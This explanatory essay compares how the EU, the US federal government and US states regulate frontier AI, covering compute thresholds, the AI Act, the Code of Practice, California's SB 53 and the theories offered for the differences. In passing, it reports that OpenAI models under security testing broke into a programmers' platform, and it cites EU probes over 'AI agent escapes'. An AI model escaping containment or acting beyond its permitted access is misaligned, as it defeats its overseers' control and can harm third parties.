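# Why the EU, the United States and international bodies regulate frontier AI at different speeds and with different priorities

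## What counts as regulating frontier AI early or broadly

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyze documents and do many other tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Governments have responded to them at different times and with different kinds of rules. The European Union (EU) has a binding law, the AI Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policies of eight jurisdictions, finds that the country relies mainly on executive orders, existing agencies and state laws. International bodies have mostly issued principles and voluntary guidelines. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five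 jurisdictions, lists among them the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the G7's Hiroshima process.

Whether Europe regulated AI early and broadly while the United States waited, as is often said, depends on which date one uses and what one counts as a rule. The answer for frontier models also differs from the answer for AI in general.

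### What a computation threshold measures

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the EU's executive, describes the models at issue as the most advanced of their time, built by a handful of companies. A company could not tell from this description whether the law applies to its next model. Capability tests would be the natural measure, but they go out of date quickly, and a developer can run them only on a model that already exists. Lawmakers have therefore started from the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to count. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve.

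The unit is the floating-point operation, in practice one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) refers to the total performed during training, not the number performed per second. The two are easy to confuse because engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for both, and even *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the American threshold as a rate. A computing cluster that performed 10^18 operations every second would reach 10^25 after about 116 days and 10^26 after a little over three years. The total measures how much arithmetic a developer used in training, which is at best indirect evidence of what the finished model can do and weaker evidence still of how much harm it could cause.

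The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the current text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The model then counts as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and its provider takes on extra duties. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. It must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

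American lawmakers have chosen a figure ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Because the number is part of the Act's definition, a developer cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless. The same threshold appears in a failed Utah bill and in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

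Neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. The EU's was reportedly a middle ground between factions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26 (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). Counting computation is practical because training on this scale takes so much planning that a provider should know in advance that it will cross the line. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights this point from the Act's recitals. Computation is also a proxy for cost. A California Legislature bill analysis includes a supporting statement that companies above 10^26 spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, paired 10^26 with an explicit cost of $100 million.

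What a fixed compute threshold covers also changes over time. Cheaper hardware brings more developers above it each year, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

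### Rules that bind and rules that do not

A binding rule is one that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The European Commission can demand information from providers of the most advanced models, request the withdrawal of a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A voluntary code may describe the same conduct in as much detail, but companies are free to ignore it, as they are with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Statements of principle are looser still. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments drew attention to the risks of frontier systems but created no duty enforceable against developers.

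A document's legal form does not reliably show how binding it is. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 never went through Congress, but *Comparing Apples to Oranges* treats it as binding because it required developers of very large models to report the computation they used. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models falls between voluntary and binding. Providers need not sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet the EU AI Act's compulsory duties.

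A rule can also have legal force before anyone is able to carry it out. A statute can create a duty that cannot take effect until technical standards are finished or the regulator hires staff. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore assess each jurisdiction's whole portfolio of instruments rather than its most famous law, and they do not treat a commitment on paper as proof of compliance. That precaution seems right for a comparison in which only one side has a famous law.

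### How much the rules cover

The breadth of a set of rules is how many kinds of AI system, company and harm it covers. The AI Act is broad. It bans some uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, requires that people be told when they are dealing with some AI systems, and adds duties for general-purpose models. SB 53 is narrow. It concerns catastrophic risk from the few developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations.

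A law that covers few developers can still be strict. The FRONTIER Act would reach only developers above the same line, but it would allow federal orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A country with a narrow frontier law can also regulate AI broadly through other laws. US agencies apply older statutes on credit, employment and consumer protection to AI, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026. SB 53 is best compared with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because comparing it with the entire Act exaggerates the difference between the two systems.

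In a federal country, the breadth of regulation also depends on how far federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Representative Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary that replaced this with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that this would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. If federal law required an audit every two years, for example, the original clause could block a new state law requiring one every year, whereas a floor would leave it in place. At the end of November 2026 Congress had enacted neither version.

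### Four dates

Whether a law counts as early also depends on which date we use: when a government proposes it, when the legislature adopts it, when its duties begin to apply, or when an authority later enforces them. These dates can be far apart, as they are for the AI Act, so the claim that the EU was first means something different for each one.

The Commission proposed the Act early, in April 2021, when the EU was ahead on AI in general but had not yet turned to frontier AI. The draft sorted AI applications by risk and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. According to Chun and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard. Rules for general-purpose models came in during the negotiations that followed.

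Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. Their presidents signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. By then China had issued binding measures on generative AI, and the reporting duty in Biden's order was in place. Although the EU was the first of these to adopt a comprehensive statute, others had already imposed binding requirements on the developers of the largest models.

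The AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general application date, because lawmakers wanted to keep up with the technology, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Early application of the AI Act*. This is where the EU's lead over the United States is clearest. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and California became the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety only on 29 September. However, providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

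The Commission also could not enforce its requirements for model providers in the first year after they took effect. During that year its AI Office, which supervises the providers, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office used them that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that may simply be the date of the announcement, since Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, posted about the requests that weekend.

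A request for information is only a preliminary step. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in early December 2026 to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Dating enforcement from the first formal case or the first fine would put its start after August.

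The AI Act owes much of its reputation as a broad law to its rules for high-risk systems, which will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them. At the end of 2026, the EU is enforcing its rules on frontier models, but a large part of its broader regime does not yet apply.

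Starting early is also different from moving fast. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years to get from proposal to signature, and more than five before enforcement powers applied. A US president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

### How to test an explanation

An explanation of these differences has to be capable of failing. Each one should yield predictions about timing (who acts on which of the four dates), about breadth, and about priorities, meaning the harms that a government addresses first. The useful evidence then comes from cases where rival explanations predict different things. The headline contrast between Brussels and Washington cannot settle much, because all five of the main explanations fit it:

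- Regulatory tradition: Europeans and Americans differ over whether the state should act before harm occurs or afterward.
- Lawmaking institutions: some systems have more veto points, stages at which one actor can stop a proposal.
- Industry interests: companies press for the rules that suit them, and governments shield firms that matter to their economies.
- Rivalry between states: governments hold back, or concentrate on security threats, for fear of falling behind a competitor.
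- Elections and incidents: new governments and public failures open or close the way for rules.

Changes within one jurisdiction are more informative because some of these causes stay nearly constant. European legal tradition was much the same in 2026 as in 2024, yet the EU delayed its high-risk rules, so tradition alone cannot explain the delay. Timing and breadth also affect each other. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* attributes the AI Act's long passage partly to its coverage, since a detailed classification of uses takes longer to negotiate. A late date may therefore reflect an ambitious text rather than lobbying or veto points.

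Utah's HB 286 helps distinguish between rival explanations. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican wrote it, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Republican White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and that the bill died in the Senate. If a general American distaste for regulating before harm occurs were decisive, the committee in this conservative state should have blocked the bill. Its defeat in the Senate fits an explanation based on veto points, and the White House's opposition fits one based on national rivalry, since competition with other countries concerns a president more than a state legislator. Industry pressure on the White House would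 produce the same sequence of events.

Connecticut provides limited evidence on that last possibility. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the state's broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Open opposition from a trade group was therefore not enough to stop a state law in 2026, but this is little evidence of what companies can achieve when a White House supports them.

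## What the EU and the United States have adopted, and what each puts first

The EU regulates frontier models through a single statute, which it has amended once and supplemented with a voluntary code. US federal policy consists of presidential orders and plans, and it changed direction when a new president took office. Several states have also passed frontier laws. The table lists the main steps in order.

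| Date | Jurisdiction | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US federal | Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Binding reporting duty for developers of very large models |
| 13 June 2024 | EU | Signature of the AI Act | Binding, in stages |
| January 2025 | US federal | Executive Order 14148 | Revokes Order 14110 |
| July 2025 | US federal | AI Action Plan | Policy plan |
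| July 2025 | EU | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties of model providers begin to apply | Binding, without Commission enforcement for a year |
| 29 September 2025 | California | SB 53 | Binding |
| December 2025 | US federal | Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies, not states |
| March 2026 | US federal | National Policy Framework | Proposal for legislation |
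| By April 2026 | New York | Revised RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 | US federal | National security order affecting two Anthropic models | Binding |
| July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus amends the AI Act | Binding |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin | Binding |
| 24 August 2026 | EU | First formal requests for information | First step of enforcement |
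| By September 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | Binding |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | Binding |

### Two tiers of duties in the AI Act

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it and give that information to the authorities or to companies that build products on the model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, for example, needs this information because it cannot see how the model was made and may have legal duties of its own. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties do not require the provider to assess whether its model is dangerous.

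That obligation comes with the second tier. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. They must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, loss of human control over models, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. This list is broader than what the American state laws count as catastrophe. A developer that tested only for help with weapons and hacking would miss much of it.

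When the Commission designates a model below the 10^25 threshold, it may also consider the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Several of these criteria concern what a model does once people use it, which training compute does not measure. The recitals reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* let a provider ask for a reassessment later.

The rules are less certain for unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this exclusion leaves a structural gap, because the duties on testing, incidents and security apply only if a company places the model on the EU market. The gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that models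 under security testing had broken into a platform for programmers.

The argument is strongest for a model that its developer never means to sell. Duties start sooner for a model intended for the market, because the European Commission explains that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company could still test a model internally for months before deciding whether to release it, and the text is unclear about the company's duties to the Commission during that time.

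### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes how a provider can meet them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last concerns only models with systemic risk. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* mentions unbiased assessments of systemic risk and working internal reporting channels among the Code's contents. When the Commission published the final version of the Code in July 2025, Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs".

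In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission has since said that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, so the signatures are not evidence that the companies would have accepted the same commitments without a law.

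The EU has a second code with a similar name, on the transparency of AI-generated content. More than 180 organizations have signed it. It covers labels on synthetic images, video, audio and text, so a company's signature is not evidence of how it handles systemic risk.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office alone enforces the model rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Frontier developers therefore deal with one regulator instead of one in each of the 27 member states. National authorities supervise most other systems.

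The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date given by both Mätzler and Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. They cannot have gone out on 29 August, the other date given, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August and quoted Virkkunen on the powers the Commission had used that week. Borak (2026) reported the same day that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

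One of the two sets of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She added that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

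The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summary of training content or taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. Press reports that merge the two sets give the impression that the Commission questioned more than 30 frontier developers about catastrophic risks. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set.

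Accounts differ on how far a company must answer a request for information. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Mondaq explains that a simple request creates no duty to reply, although a misleading reply can bring a fine. For models, Euractiv describes a legal duty to reply but says that a company risks a fine only if it also ignores a second request. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* is stricter. It allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not mention a second request. The Commission has not had to test this publicly.

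The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a large developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request or refusing to give the Commission access to a model. If the answers to a request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

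To use these powers, the office needs people who understand the models. It had more than 140 staff in the first half of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission announced 38 more on 31 July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If nobody left in the meantime, the total would be around 180. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing. The office also has channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on other firms' models, through which it may learn things that a provider would leave out of a written reply.

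### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the government. It also set out broad principles on safety and security, responsible innovation, workers' and civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, the government's own use of AI, and global leadership. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research center, describes this policy as converging with the EU's, with a shared emphasis on safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and did not replace it with an equivalent.

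In its first six months, the Trump administration dropped Biden's safety rules but continued antitrust cases against the largest technology companies. CERRE interprets this as a bet that competition would push companies toward safe products, although the administration may have continued the cases only because it inherited them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to accelerate innovation, build AI infrastructure in the United States, and spread American AI technology abroad. Accompanying orders sped up permits for data centers and promoted the export of chips, models, software and standards as a package, which the White House calls the American AI technology stack.

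After Congress declined to suspend state AI laws, the president signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which set a policy of systematically challenging them. In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework in which it asked for federal legislation, including preemption of state laws. Neither document cancels a state law, which remains in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. An executive order directs only federal agencies.

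The order may still have made states more cautious. In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, with duties to manage the risk of discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Under pressure from the federal government and industry, the state delayed the law and then rewrote it on 14 May 2026, removing the risk-management and impact-assessment duties. Companies had been asking for the same changes, so it is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed.

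The federal government has also used its powers directly. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two of its most powerful models to comply with a national security order (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The order makes it hard to describe federal policy as a refusal to regulate. No federal statute required Anthropic to publish a safety plan, but the government could still restrict the use of a finished model. In September 2026, by contrast, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

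### What the state frontier laws require

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information. It places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenues of more than $500 million. They must publish, and keep up to date, how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, decide whether to deploy a model, secure it, respond to critical safety incidents and use technical standards. The law lets them choose the measures. Its effect depends on whether journalists, customers and officials read what the companies publish and notice when the companies depart from it.

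A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenues in the billions, while the EU's cap rises with turnover.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required a means of shutting a model down, safety and testing protocols, and assessments audited by a third party. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 because he thought it might impair innovation. SB 53 therefore shows how much regulation California was prepared to impose, after a stricter bill had failed, on an industry based largely in the state.

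New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 when the legislature passed it in 2025, but the final 2026 version is much closer to SB 53. CERRE attributes the change to a wish to reduce friction between the states. The law applies from 1 January 2027 and keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer that already complies in California should have little new to write for New York, but it will need a faster procedure for reporting incidents.

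Illinois went further by requiring outside checks. According to Huxiu, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, covers development as well as deployment and requires developers to undergo an annual third-party audit. The main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model. The audit gives someone outside the company a reason to compare its conduct with its published plan every year, which neither SB 53 nor public signatures to the Code of Practice can do on their own. As introduced in 2025, two other California bills dealt with who would do such work. SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors.

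The states may regulate internal models better than the EU does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model and to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, even if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. Whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model depends on how one reads its exclusion for research and development. In every other respect the AI Act requires more. It covers more models, more kinds of harm, copyright and the needs of companies that build on the models, and its regulator can demand evidence in private.

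### What each government puts first

CERRE offers a common list for comparing priorities. It starts with preventing harm to health, safety, the environment and consumers, and protecting fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Next is the promotion of innovation and industrial policy, which means support for domestic companies and strategic sectors. The list also includes the effects of AI on work, health care and the rest of society, and ends with national security and digital sovereignty, by which CERRE means less dependence on foreign companies and countries.

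Every jurisdiction that CERRE examines has all of these objectives, but in a different order. No government publishes a ranking, and official texts tend to name every goal at once. A better guide is which goals a text turns into duties, money or orders, and which goal gives way when two conflict. CERRE's judgments also need some care, because Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper, and one of its recommendations is that the EU should exercise only moderate control. The paper does, however, assign responsibility for its views to the author alone.

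Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) begins with the aim "to improve the functioning of the internal market" rather than with safety. This is partly because the EU based the Act on its treaty power to harmonize national laws so that products can circulate freely. The rest of the text better shows the EU's order of priorities in 2023 and 2024. Most of the Act's provisions prevent harm or protect fundamental rights, and it promotes innovation chiefly by trying not to regulate low-risk uses. National security and industrial policy are secondary, partly because member states have more responsibility for them.

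The EU then gave higher priority to innovation and industrial policy. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published shortly after the Act, called for the EU to roll parts of it back. In April 2025 the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, a package of support for the European AI industry. Its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published in October, starts from the premise that AI capabilities "promise to reshape entire industries and the public sector". A month later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The final law delayed the high-risk rules, putting competitiveness ahead of protection where the two conflicted.

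The EU as a whole has not put innovation before safety, since it relaxed the timetable for ordinary high-risk uses but kept it for the most capable models. The duties of model providers and the Commission's enforcement powers both began on schedule, and the AI Office gained staff. The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform.

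Security and sovereignty later rose quickly among the EU's priorities. In June 2026 the Commission presented measures that would favor European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. A document on cybersecurity that the Council of the European Union circulated in July describes the AI Act as a means of managing "risks of cyber misuse". The first information requests also reflect the concern with security, since one set was largely about protecting models from theft and monitoring how people use them. The other set was about copyright, which suggests that the office also began where a breach was easiest to prove, because anyone can see that a company has not published a summary.

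The White House has reordered its priorities more than Brussels has. Biden's 2023 executive order put safety and security first among its principles, followed closely by civil rights, workers and consumers. The 2025 Action Plan describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and its three aims are innovation, infrastructure and exports. The plan still covers fundamental rights, but freedom of expression has replaced privacy and non-discrimination. Although it is optimistic about AI's wider social effects, it gives them relatively little attention because it relies on the AI industry to bring the benefits to the rest of the economy. By mid-2026, Washington was prepared to give a developer a binding order on national security grounds.

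The states have kept closer to the 2023 order of priorities, with harm prevention first. California and New York concentrate on catastrophic risk from a few large developers, while Texas forbids AI systems that encourage self-harm or crime and bars public authorities from using AI for social scoring. Concern for innovation has limited how far the states go, as the veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of the Colorado law show. Industrial policy and sovereignty hardly appear in these laws, and states have little reason to include them, since foreign and defense policy belong to the federal government.

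### How governments use their power over companies

CERRE also compares the means governments use. They can control companies directly, through regulation or instructions, or indirectly influence how much power private companies hold, mainly through competition law. A government that faces a few very powerful developers can supervise them closely, try to create more competitors, or do both. A small number of companies is easier to supervise, but those companies are better able to resist the regulator or win it over.

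In the EU, the AI Act gives the Commission control over model providers, while competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, are meant to keep markets open to rivals. These two approaches have so far had little to do with each other, since none of the EU's major competition cases in the digital sector has directly concerned AI. The AI Act's chapter on models rests on the assumption that a handful of companies will continue to dominate the field, and the AI Office reinforced that assumption by negotiating the Code of Practice largely with those companies.

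CERRE argues that since July 2025 US federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model, in which companies serve the state's aims. The evidence in the plan itself is thin. CERRE relies on the fact that the plan contains little about private companies and much about what the government intends to do at every level of the industry, and it concedes that the same facts could mean that the companies have captured the government. The national security order of June 2026 fits the first reading, because Anthropic gave up access to its own products. The voluntary accord of September fits it less well, because a government that fully controlled its companies would have little need for a promise.

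The EU and the United States also want different things from other countries. The EU wrote the AI Act hoping that standards developed under it would spread, which would help European companies that already follow them. The Action Plan calls for other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards, and for the United States to stop its adversaries from "free riding on our innovation and investment". These aims conflicted in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew the two models. Virkkunen answered that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful new models, which the EU can regulate only if their makers offer them there.

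## Regulatory tradition and public values as the explanation

Many accounts of the transatlantic difference begin with culture. On this view, Europeans expect public authorities to prevent harm and protect rights, while Americans expect markets to work and courts to deal with injuries afterward. The best-known version comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, she contrasts a "rights-driven" European model of digital regulation with a "market-driven" American one and a state-driven Chinese one.

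The American model rests on the belief that government intervention makes markets less efficient and limits individual liberty. The European model comes from the concern that an unregulated digital economy will damage fundamental rights and democratic institutions and distribute its gains unfairly. According to Bradford, Americans often say that governments don't understand technology, while Europeans worry more that technology companies don't understand constitutional democracy. The United States also treats free speech as the fundamental right, while the EU weighs it against others, such as dignity and privacy.

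The best evidence that tradition shapes the American approach is that even the Biden administration, which wanted more protection, relied mainly on existing laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments from 15 companies after publishing its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson, in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, attributes this to the country's "traditional restraint in directly regulating technology". She led the work on the Blueprint, so she knows the reasoning firsthand but also has an interest in defending her record. The Trump administration, which disagreed with Biden on almost everything else about AI, explicitly opposed creating a new federal AI regulator in its March 2026 framework, as the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* points out. A shared tradition is a plausible reason that both administrations did without a new regulator.

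### Fundamental rights and product safety in the AI Act

The European half of this explanation has a firmer legal basis. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since December 2009, protects human dignity, privacy, personal data and equal treatment, among other things. It binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. It generally does not bind companies directly, so EU lawmakers who want a company to respect these rights usually have to write the duty into an ordinary law.

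The AI Act addresses fundamental rights in several places. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit, where the main danger is unfair treatment rather than physical injury. Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

The AI Act's procedures come from a different tradition, EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and elevators. That law sets essential requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks and documents that its product conforms, attaches the CE mark and puts it on sale, and national authorities then police the market. Under the AI Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants will have to follow much the same steps.

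Chun and colleagues describe the Act as a product-safety law to which Parliament added fundamental rights against pressure from the Commission. This account is slightly too simple, since the Commission's own 2021 draft already banned social scoring by public authorities. Parliament's influence is clearer in the duty to assess effects on rights. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, called regulation "an opportunity to express our values".

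The two traditions do not fit together easily. An engineer can test whether an elevator cable will hold but has no comparable test for whether a system respects human dignity. The chapter on general-purpose models also borrows less from product law than the rest of the Act, because a provider needs no CE mark or certificate before releasing a model. European legal tradition therefore explains the high-risk rules better than the frontier rules, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

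### How different the two traditions are

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks Bradford exaggerates the contrast. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), he looks at what governments do rather than what they say. The US government has paid for much of the research behind Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. In Europe, the treaties of 1951 and 1957 that began integration were about markets and did not mention individual rights. The European Court of Justice began to review European measures for violations of such rights only in 1969.

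Huq also compares European law on paper with its enforcement. The privacy campaign group noyb, which he cites, found that about 85% of complaints under the EU's data protection law were still undecided after five years. The AI Act may have a similar weakness, since it often leaves companies to judge the risks of their own systems or relies on standards bodies that industry dominates.

His evidence on subsidies shows that "market-driven" is a poor description of American technology policy. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that matters here, because a government can subsidize chip factories and still be reluctant to impose duties on the companies that use the chips. His objection to Bradford's method is more serious. She claims only that ideology shapes each model's central tendency, so a defender can dismiss any contrary case as an exception. The precautionary principle comes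 closest to offering a prediction that could turn out false.

### Precaution and the timing of rules

Under the precautionary principle, a government need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU wrote the principle into its treaties for environmental policy. In 2000 the Commission set out how to apply it to health as well, adding that precautionary measures should be proportionate and open to review as evidence improves. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof to producers, who must show that their products are safe.

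If regulatory tradition explains the difference, a precautionary government should propose and adopt rules before anyone has documented much harm, while one that rejects precaution should wait for injuries and then rely on lawsuits or targeted rules. The EU's April 2021 proposal to regulate AI in general fits this prediction. The EU's rules for frontier models fit it less well, because lawmakers added them only after ChatGPT appeared.

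The EU's frontier AI rules are precautionary in form. A model that crosses the computation threshold triggers duties for its provider before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, and a provider that disagrees bears the burden of proof. But California's law also relies on a computation threshold, which suggests that American lawmakers do not always wait for harm before regulating.

*The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel, gives another reason to doubt that such habits are fixed. It compares European and American rules on health, safety and environmental risks over five decades. The United States was generally stricter from the 1960s until about 1990. In 1978, for example, it restricted ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosol cans before most of Europe did. After 1990 the EU was generally stricter. It adopted tougher rules than the United States on genetically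 modified food and industrial chemicals, while American regulation of new risks slowed.

Vogel gives three causes for the change: public demand for protection, the preferences of influential officials, and the criteria officials use to assess risk. In Europe, food scares and other failures increased public demand, and the precautionary principle made it easier to act on uncertain evidence. In the United States, demand weakened, Republicans became more hostile to regulation, and officials required more scientific proof before acting.

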